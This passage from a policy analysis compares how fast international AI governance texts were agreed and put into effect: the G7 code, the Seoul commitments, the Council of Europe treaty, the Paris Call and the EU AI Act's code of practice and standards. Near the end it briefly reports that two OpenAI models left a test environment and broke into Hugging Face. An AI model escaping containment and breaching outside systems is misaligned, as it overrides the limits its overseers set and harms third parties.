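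Wilkinson and colleagues observe that most AI governance efforts stop at transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint, and that few try to limit what developers build. A government gives up little by joining such an effort, so it has little reason to hold out for different wording. In Farrell and Simcoe's model of a standards contest, this corresponds to a vested interest close to zero, and the parties settle almost at once.

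Leaving out the hard parts does not guarantee speed, however. The UN's dialogue on AI does not write binding rules either, yet it took far longer to begin. The G7 also had far fewer members and a draft to work from. Governments' later attempts to add monitoring, numbers and legal duties are better evidence that the omissions saved time.

### Adding monitoring to the G7 code

Italy took over the G7 presidency in 2024 and made the code's use one of its priorities. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024), the G7 asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with a large permanent staff, to find a way to monitor how organisations applied the code. The OECD launched a questionnaire for this purpose on 7 February 2025, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.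 This was 15 months after the code was agreed, about three times as long as it had taken to agree on the code.

Even then, it barely counts as monitoring, because companies decide whether to answer and the OECD publishes their answers without reviewing or verifying them. Readers can learn what a company says it does about model security, for example, but not whether it does it.

Participation has grown. Nineteen organisations took part in the first round in April 2025, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and the total for that year was 25. By late November 2026 the register listed 35 reports for 2026. At least 15 of the first 25 organisations had reported again, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, though Amazon and SoftBank had not.

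The totals overstate how much the reports reveal about frontier AI. Most of the organisations do not train frontier models. They include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and a preparatory school in South Korea that has reported in both years. No Chinese company appears on the register, and neither does Mistral AI, the best-known French developer.

The arrangement's one real strength is that OECD staff can revise the questionnaire without asking the G7 to renegotiate the code. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* describes a second version, launched around the end of May 2026, that is simpler to complete, makes answers easier to compare and covers AI agents. The 31 organisations that reported between June and September all answered the new questions. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of them build or deploy agents, and 20 of those described specific ways of identifying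 the risks. Only 8 described assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach, rather than just the model.

This information is useful, and collecting it required no negotiation among governments. But the questions about agents came 31 months after the code. At the pace METR measured, the time horizon of frontier models grew about 160-fold over that period.

### The thresholds nobody agreed on

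In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signers included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

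That last promise is far stricter than anything in the G7 code. The companies could accept it because each one set its own thresholds.

In 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, all among the 20 signers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit. The other nine published theirs after it, most in the weeks around the Paris deadline, which is good evidence that the deadline had an effect. The remaining eight signers, including Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu AI, did not appear in the count, and no official body was responsible for following up with them.

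OpenAI and Anthropic have since revised their published frameworks to take account of less careful competitors. Both changes are hard to reconcile with the promise not to develop a model whose risks are too high, which made no exception for what rivals do. The commitments contain no procedure for deciding whether a company has broken them.

The same problem arose over a smaller matter, the signers' promise to be open about how they applied their frameworks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short document on its safety tests about three weeks later. In August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its promise. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

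On the second day of the Seoul summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would work on common thresholds for severe risks, with help from companies and researchers, before the Paris summit. That summit produced no such thresholds.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) had considered this a promising task for a small group. It compared three possible groups of countries. It rated the first, the Seoul Declaration's original signatories (ten allied or friendly countries and the EU), high on responsiveness and low on legitimacy, and suggested they could write safety thresholds, for example. It suggested that the second, which would include China, start with something that builds trust, such as incident response plans. The third, a worldwide group, would be slowest and best suited to standards that benefit from wide participation.

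The ranking is sensible, but it was too optimistic about thresholds. Like-minded governments can quickly agree that a risk is serious, but a threshold also determines which company has to stop and when. In 2024 most of the companies affected were American, so the burden fell unequally on the signatories even though they shared many values. Measurement was also an obstacle, because no test at the time could reliably show, for example, how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon.

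### Adding legal duties

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries that is separate from the EU, chose to write a treaty. Its Committee on Artificial Intelligence first met in April 2022, and the Council adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. The work took more than four and a half years, counting from 2019, when a predecessor committee began studying whether a convention was feasible.

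The convention's rules are imprecise despite the extra time. Parties must make sure that AI activities are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention applies in full to public authorities and companies acting for them, but each country can either apply it to other companies or address their risks through "other appropriate measures". Countries can also exempt activities that protect national security. Negotiators made these concessions partly to keep the United States and other non-members involved.

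The convention opened for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day, but signing did not bind them to its obligations. The convention takes effect three to four months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council, have ratified it. At the end of 2025, almost 16 months after the first signatures, no signatory had ratified it.

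The comparison with the quick texts is not entirely fair, because the convention mainly protects people's rights when governments use AI, while the summits concentrated on frontier models. The comparison still shows that making an agreement binding achieves little by itself. The negotiators spent five times as long as the G7 and produced broad principles, which the signatories then had to take through their own legislatures. Ratification would make the commitments more durable, because a country that wanted to leave would have to give about three months' notice.

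### What changed with the governments

Unlike the international texts, Biden's executive order included a numerical threshold and a legal duty to report. Yet Biden signed it only about three months after the White House announced that it was working on an order. A president can move this fast because an executive order doesn't need the agreement of other countries or a vote in Congress.

A later president can undo an executive order just as easily. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden had signed it. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required companies to report every quarter, but had not finalized it by the time he did.

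The White House commitments were never legally binding. The companies promised to keep them until regulation covered the same issues, and by July 2024 the number of signers had grown to 16. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 on what they had published, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, with 83% of the available points, and the average was a little over half. Eleven companies got no points for protecting model weights. The scores cover only published information, so a company with good but confidential security would also get no points in that category, though the public cannot verify a promise without published evidence.

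The summits' focus changed with their hosts. Britain called the first one a "safety" summit, France held an "action" summit in February 2025, and India held an "impact" summit in February 2026. Leicht argues that Britain failed to establish a permanent series on safety because other governments began to care about AI and no longer wanted to follow the British agenda. The Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI had about 60 signatories, including China. The United States refused to sign, and so did Britain, which had organised the first summit under a different government. British officials complained that the statement did not adequately address national security.

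In New Delhi, 88 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration, about three times as many as at Bletchley Park. This time they included the United States, Britain and China. The subject had broadened from the dangers of frontier models to access, economic growth and social benefits, and many more governments wanted an agreement on these.

Some quick agreements outlast the governments that wrote them. Companies still report under the Hiroshima code, although at least five of the G7 countries, including the United States, have changed leaders since October 2023. The OECD's staff keep the process going whoever holds office. Basel's supervisors had a similar advantage, because their Committee kept its staff and its unfinished work when governments changed. The summits have no permanent secretariat, so each host can start again with its own priorities.

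### The network of safety institutes

In May 2024 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced plans for a network of AI safety institutes. The network first met in San Francisco that November, with nine countries and the EU as members.

Institutes from Britain, Singapore and the United States had already run a joint trial on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Their tests were similar, but slight differences in method, and in how they had optimised the model to run, could change the results. Governments applying a rule that depends on test scores could therefore disagree about whether a model has crossed a limit. Singapore then led a test of two models in ten languages, and a third exercise in July 2025 covered AI agents.

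Leicht writes that the US government nearly closed its AI Safety Institute by accident. In June 2025 the Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain had already changed "Safety" to "Security" in its own institute's name that February. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" as well and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

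The new name may have helped the network survive. An administration that had rejected a "safety" agenda could still support better measurement, and the institutes needed comparable tests under either name. The drawback is a narrower aim. Experts can agree on how to measure a dangerous ability without agreeing on how much of it is acceptable, and the network has no authority to set that limit.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

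On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron brought about 50 leaders, executives and researchers together in Paris and by video. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents the result as a structured framework for cooperation. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups. The statement remained open, and by the next day the list on Government.nl also included Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but no longer included Sakana AI, a Japanese developer.

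The published copies also differ slightly in wording. The French and Dutch versions include verification among the results that the participants urgently want, while the Canadian version does not. Countries would have to resolve such a difference in a treaty, but it matters little in a non-binding text.

The Call is more specific than the Bletchley Declaration. Developers promised to have ways to shut down the models they control, even during training and internal use. This promise would cover models that are never released to the public, to which rules about releases don't apply. The signatories also agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to create a shared public repository for them. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

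Other passages are much weaker. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", which a company could do without changing anything. The evaluation framework is supposed to "keep pace with advances in frontier model capabilities", but the text sets no date for the first version and names nobody to update it. The text also contains no common limit on risk, two and a half years after the ministers in Seoul said they would work on one.

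The coverage is narrower than in Seoul, too. Stanciuc reports that Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did xAI or any Chinese company. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States has not signed. More countries supported the vaguer declaration in New Delhi nine months earlier. In these texts, at least, governments have had to choose between wide support and specific promises.

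### What the quick agreements left behind

Supporters of the quick agreements reasonably reply that the documents mattered less than the people and methods that came with them. In their view, the Bletchley summit should not be judged by its declaration alone, because it also gave governments a reason to build expertise they lacked.

The case that the summits made a difference is strongest for evaluation. Before 2023, no government had an institute that could test a frontier model. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the Bletchley summit, and in late 2024 the two jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The American institute continued after the executive order was revoked, and the British one was still testing new frontier models in 2026. The Bletchley countries also commissioned a scientific report on AI risks, led by Yoshua Bengio, with new editions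 in January 2025 and February 2026. Governments would probably have built some of this anyway after ChatGPT's success, but probably fewer would have done so within a year without the summits.

The evidence on habits is mixed. Companies that reported under the Hiroshima code said they had benefited internally, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Reporting Framework*. These companies had volunteered, so their satisfaction is weak evidence about companies that did not. The repeat reports are better evidence, because reporting a second time costs money and nobody required it.

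The Medicare breach was a harder test, and the voluntary system failed it. The G7 code asks developers to work towards sharing information about incidents, including with governments. OpenAI had the right contacts and had publicly reported on its practices under that code in April 2025, and Australia was a founding member of the institutes' network. But OpenAI had no deadline for reporting the breach and did not report it promptly.

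Some of the promises have since become law. California's requirement for safety frameworks, in force since January 2026, is close to what the Seoul signers had promised voluntarily, and the EU's code of practice contains a similar provision. Legislators could write the requirement more easily because a dozen companies had already shown what a framework looks like. Under the California law, developers can still change their frameworks, but they have to publish the new version and explain their reasons within 30 days. A company that violates the law risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, rather than the criticism it risked by ignoring its Seoul commitment.

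## One EU law with a fast code and slow technical standards

California wrote its requirement for safety frameworks into the law itself. The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, leaves much of its detail to two kinds of supporting text. One is harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that the European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A company that follows them is legally presumed to comply with the Act. The other is the code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to the Act's duties for developers of models such as GPT and Gemini. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted the code after consulting companies, researchers and civil society groups.

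The experts finished the code in just over nine months, while the standards bodies took 38 months to publish their first harmonised standard for the Act.

### How the first standard took three years

CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, write the standards in a joint committee they set up in June 2021. Under EU product law since 1985, legislators have stated the essential requirements and standards bodies have filled in the technical detail. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission called the standards bodies' work a private, "consensus-based" activity.

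The Commission asked for the AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. That month, the standards bodies said the work would probably run into 2026 (Kroet 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). The Commission then updated its request and moved the deadline to August 2026, according to a timeline prepared for the Council of the EU. The bodies met the new deadline for only one standard.

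Some delay was likely from the start, because legislators were still changing the Act during the first year of drafting. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found that the technical requirements had the wrong level of detail and that it was unclear how the standards fitted together. The committee also could not adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on AI management. The Commission ruled it unsuitable because its concept of risk differed from the Act's. The standard is mainly about risks to an organisation's own objectives, while the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights.

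In October 2025 the two bodies took emergency measures, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional and temporary. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If the public consultation on a draft went well, the bodies would publish it without the usual final vote and deal with remaining comments in the next version. The law firm CMS reports that critics, including some of the drafters, thought this weakened the principle of consensus. The final vote normally takes about eight weeks, so skipping it saves little compared with a delay of well over a year. The small group of experts addressed drafting, the slower part of the process.

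The dates of the first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, show where the time went:

| Step | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | May 2023 to October 2025 | 29 months |
| Public consultation, revision and adoption | October 2025 to July 2026 | 9 months |
| Commission's review and official publication of the reference | July to October 2026 | 3 months |

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, estimates that a standard often takes 18 to 36 months from proposal to publication. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) concludes that this is too slow for AI agents. EN 18286 took slightly more than 36 months, and the remaining standards have already taken longer.

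### A law that waited for its standards

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the quality-management standard in July. The standard covers how a company organises, documents and controls its development of high-risk AI, meaning systems for uses such as hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. It has carried the presumption of compliance since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing, shows that it was still the only AI Act standard to do so a week later. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet, lists the standards on risk management, data quality, bias, human oversight and cybersecurity as drafts in July. The standards bodies had promised to have the delayed standards ready by the end of 2026.

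The duties for most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Companies could legally have met them without standards, because standards are voluntary. But they would have had to decide for themselves what the Act means by, for example, an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

The EU changed the law instead, through a set of amendments to the Act called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed them in November 2025, and the EU cited the delayed standards in the preamble to the final text. The amendments postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, by a year, to August 2028. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have applied.

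The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards are late or inadequate, but the Commission said in its reply to the Ombudsman that it was not planning to. The standards bodies therefore had little reason to expect it to use this power, so the power did not speed up the standards.

In this unusual kind of implementation lag, late voluntary standards delayed a binding law that already had a fixed start date. Companies with experts on the standards committee may benefit from such delays, although there is no evidence that any of them deliberately slowed the work. The Commission's original proposal would have strengthened the incentive to delay by making the start date depend on when the standards were ready, up to a final limit. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, so further delay to the standards will not automatically postpone the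 duties again.

### How experts wrote the code in nine months

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. All developers must document their models and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act identifies mainly by training compute, must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act called for a code of practice by 2 May 2025 to explain how companies could comply.

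The Commission opened the process on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of almost 1,000 participants. Thirteen independent experts chaired four working groups. They published drafts in November, December and March, collected comments on each draft and decided themselves what to change. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) announced the final version on 10 July. It was ten weeks late but came out three weeks before the duties began.

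By 1 August, 26 companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Kroet (2025). xAI accepted only the safety chapter and objected to the rules on copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the European Commission told developers that it would focus its enforcement for signers on whether they followed the code, which would give them less paperwork and more predictability. Meta, which did not sign, must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way. Following the code does not create the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard does, although the Commission describes the two as comparable.

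### What the safety chapter requires

The safety chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. They must write a safety framework and decide in advance what level of risk they will accept. Before releasing a model, they must assess at least four dangers: loss of human control, harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also protect the model from theft and send a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them.

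The chapter combines broad duties with a few exact numbers. Evaluations must be "state of the art", but the code does not name particular tests, so a test can become too easy without making the code obsolete. The deadlines for reporting incidents are exact: two days if a developer's model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

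The code's broad duties need further explanation later. For example, one commitment requires companies to decide who is responsible for managing risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published 15 months after the code, is a legal analysis of that commitment alone. It interprets the four roles that companies must assign, which include owning a risk and independently checking how others manage it, and turns them into a detailed checklist. The experts saved time partly by postponing some of the detail, which they could do because the AI Office can issue guidance without reopening the code. The office also chairs a taskforce of signers that discusses how to apply the code consistently, according to the European Commission.

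### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the Commission could not penalise developers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies received requests. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. No fine had become public by early December, so it is too early to know whether the code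 changes what companies do when compliance is expensive.

Staffing may limit what the AI Office can check. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). At the pace METR measured, the time horizon of frontier models had grown about eightfold between the code's publication and that date.

An incident in July 2026 raised doubts about reporting under the code. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. OpenAI had signed the code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting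 serious cybersecurity breaches. It is unclear whether this incident met the code's definition, but if Benifei is right, the deadline did not ensure that the EU was told before the blog post appeared.

### Why the code was faster

The most important difference was who could decide. In CEN and CENELEC, experts sent by national bodies look for a text that all sides can accept, and the national bodies then comment on the draft. The code's chairs had to listen to all participants but could settle the text without anyone's consent. A participant who disliked a clause could gain nothing by holding out, so the war of attrition that Farrell and Simcoe describe could not start.

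The chairs also had an easier task in some respects. The code is for a few dozen developers, while the standards have to work for thousands of companies that make anything from recruitment software to medical devices. The standards have to be specific enough for different companies to run the same check and get comparable results. So part of the difference in speed comes from the content, and appointing chairs would not have produced ten detailed technical standards in nine months.

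The fixed start date mattered too. In early July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked the EU to postpone the Act's main duties for two years. The Commission refused, and the experts published the code a week later. Without a code, developers would have had to comply on their own, or the Commission could have written binding rules itself, so companies had more to lose from a missing code than from an imperfect one. They had less reason to hurry the standards, because they could reasonably hope that the EU would postpone the duties tied to them, as it eventually did.

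### Which parts of AI are ready for standards

Even a faster committee might struggle if engineers don't yet agree on what good practice is. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, using standards on fairness and bias in language models as a case study. The interviewees thought the international standards bodies had good procedures and a strong reputation, but had trouble with fast-moving technology and with questions of values, on which countries disagree.

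Roberts and Ziosi conclude that the traditional bodies should write standards for "trailing-edge" issues, on which practice is well established, and leave "leading-edge" technical issues to specialised organisations that work between regulators and companies. The ITU report repeats this advice and cites their paper for its time estimate, so it is not independent support.

The European experience mostly fits the pattern that standards come sooner for mature practices. Companies have used quality-management systems for decades, and the standard on them came first. The drafts that needed the emergency group included those on datasets and bias. But the standard on logging was also still a draft in July 2026, even though programmers have recorded what their systems do for decades.

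For frontier models, the EU has so far followed a similar division in practice. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose AI. This avoids locking immature test methods into a text that is hard to change, but companies and the AI Office have to work out case by case which evaluations are good enough. Some narrow topics may be ready for standards sooner. For example, ISO and IEC are already drafting one for the format of incident reports.

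### Criticisms of the code

Many critics thought the developers had too much influence. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while other participants had far fewer chances to speak. Defenders of the process reply that developers know how their models are built and tested, and that the chairs published every draft for others to criticise. Meta's refusal shows that developers did not get everything they wanted, but it does not rule out undue influence, since a company can win many concessions and still reject the result.

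The text became weaker in some places. In the third draft, the chairs moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that every signer must assess to an optional list. Several lawmakers who had negotiated the Act objected that companies could now ignore risks to fundamental rights. The final version partly addresses this objection by requiring signers to look for systemic risks beyond the four named dangers and to consider fundamental rights when they do. But each company still decides whether such a risk is serious enough to assess in full. A shorter compulsory list lets developers concentrate their testing on the most severe dangers.

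The code's legitimacy is also open to question, because no parliament approved the wording and thirteen appointed experts had the final say over it. Supporters point out that elected legislators passed the Act, that the Commission and a board of member states' representatives endorsed the code, and that companies are free to comply in another way. The last argument is the least convincing, because if the AI Office judges compliance mainly by the code, most companies will treat it as the law.

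But the slower process faced much the same complaints. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory took the Commission to the European Ombudsman over the standards, arguing that a few large companies dominated the committee. The Commission cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It could not provide official figures, because the committee's platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. The committee's working documents are also confidential. In November 2026 the Ombudsman found no maladministration but asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

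Slow standard-setting can make participation less equal. The Commission acknowledged that the long duration and cost of standards work are among the main difficulties for groups representing consumers, workers and small firms. A large company can pay someone to attend meetings for three years more easily than a charity can.

### What an international network could copy

The code was quick partly because legislators had already done the slow political work. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and legislators took 39 months to agree on it, adding the chapter on general-purpose models during that time. The period from the proposal to the first enforcement powers over those models was 64 months, slightly longer than the Basel II negotiation. A standard-setting network has no such law behind it, so it cannot credibly promise that duties will begin on a fixed date whether or not the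 text is ready.

A network could still copy the drafting method. Its members could appoint a few independent chairs, give them nine months and require them to publish each draft. Members would then accept or reject the final text as a whole, so each would keep its veto but could not use it on individual clauses. A member with strong objections might still reject the package, so the method would not have resolved the dispute over Basel III's output floor. It would help most where members broadly agree on the goal and are stuck on details.

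Other countries may also benefit from the European code without joining any agreement. A developer that secures its model weights to satisfy the AI Office protects them from thieves everywhere. But reports to the AI Office do not automatically reach regulators in Australia or Japan.

Even a directly binding law leaves some delay at national level. Each EU country had to name a single contact point for market surveillance under the Act by 2 August 2025. By March 2026, only 8 of the 27 had told the Commission who theirs was.
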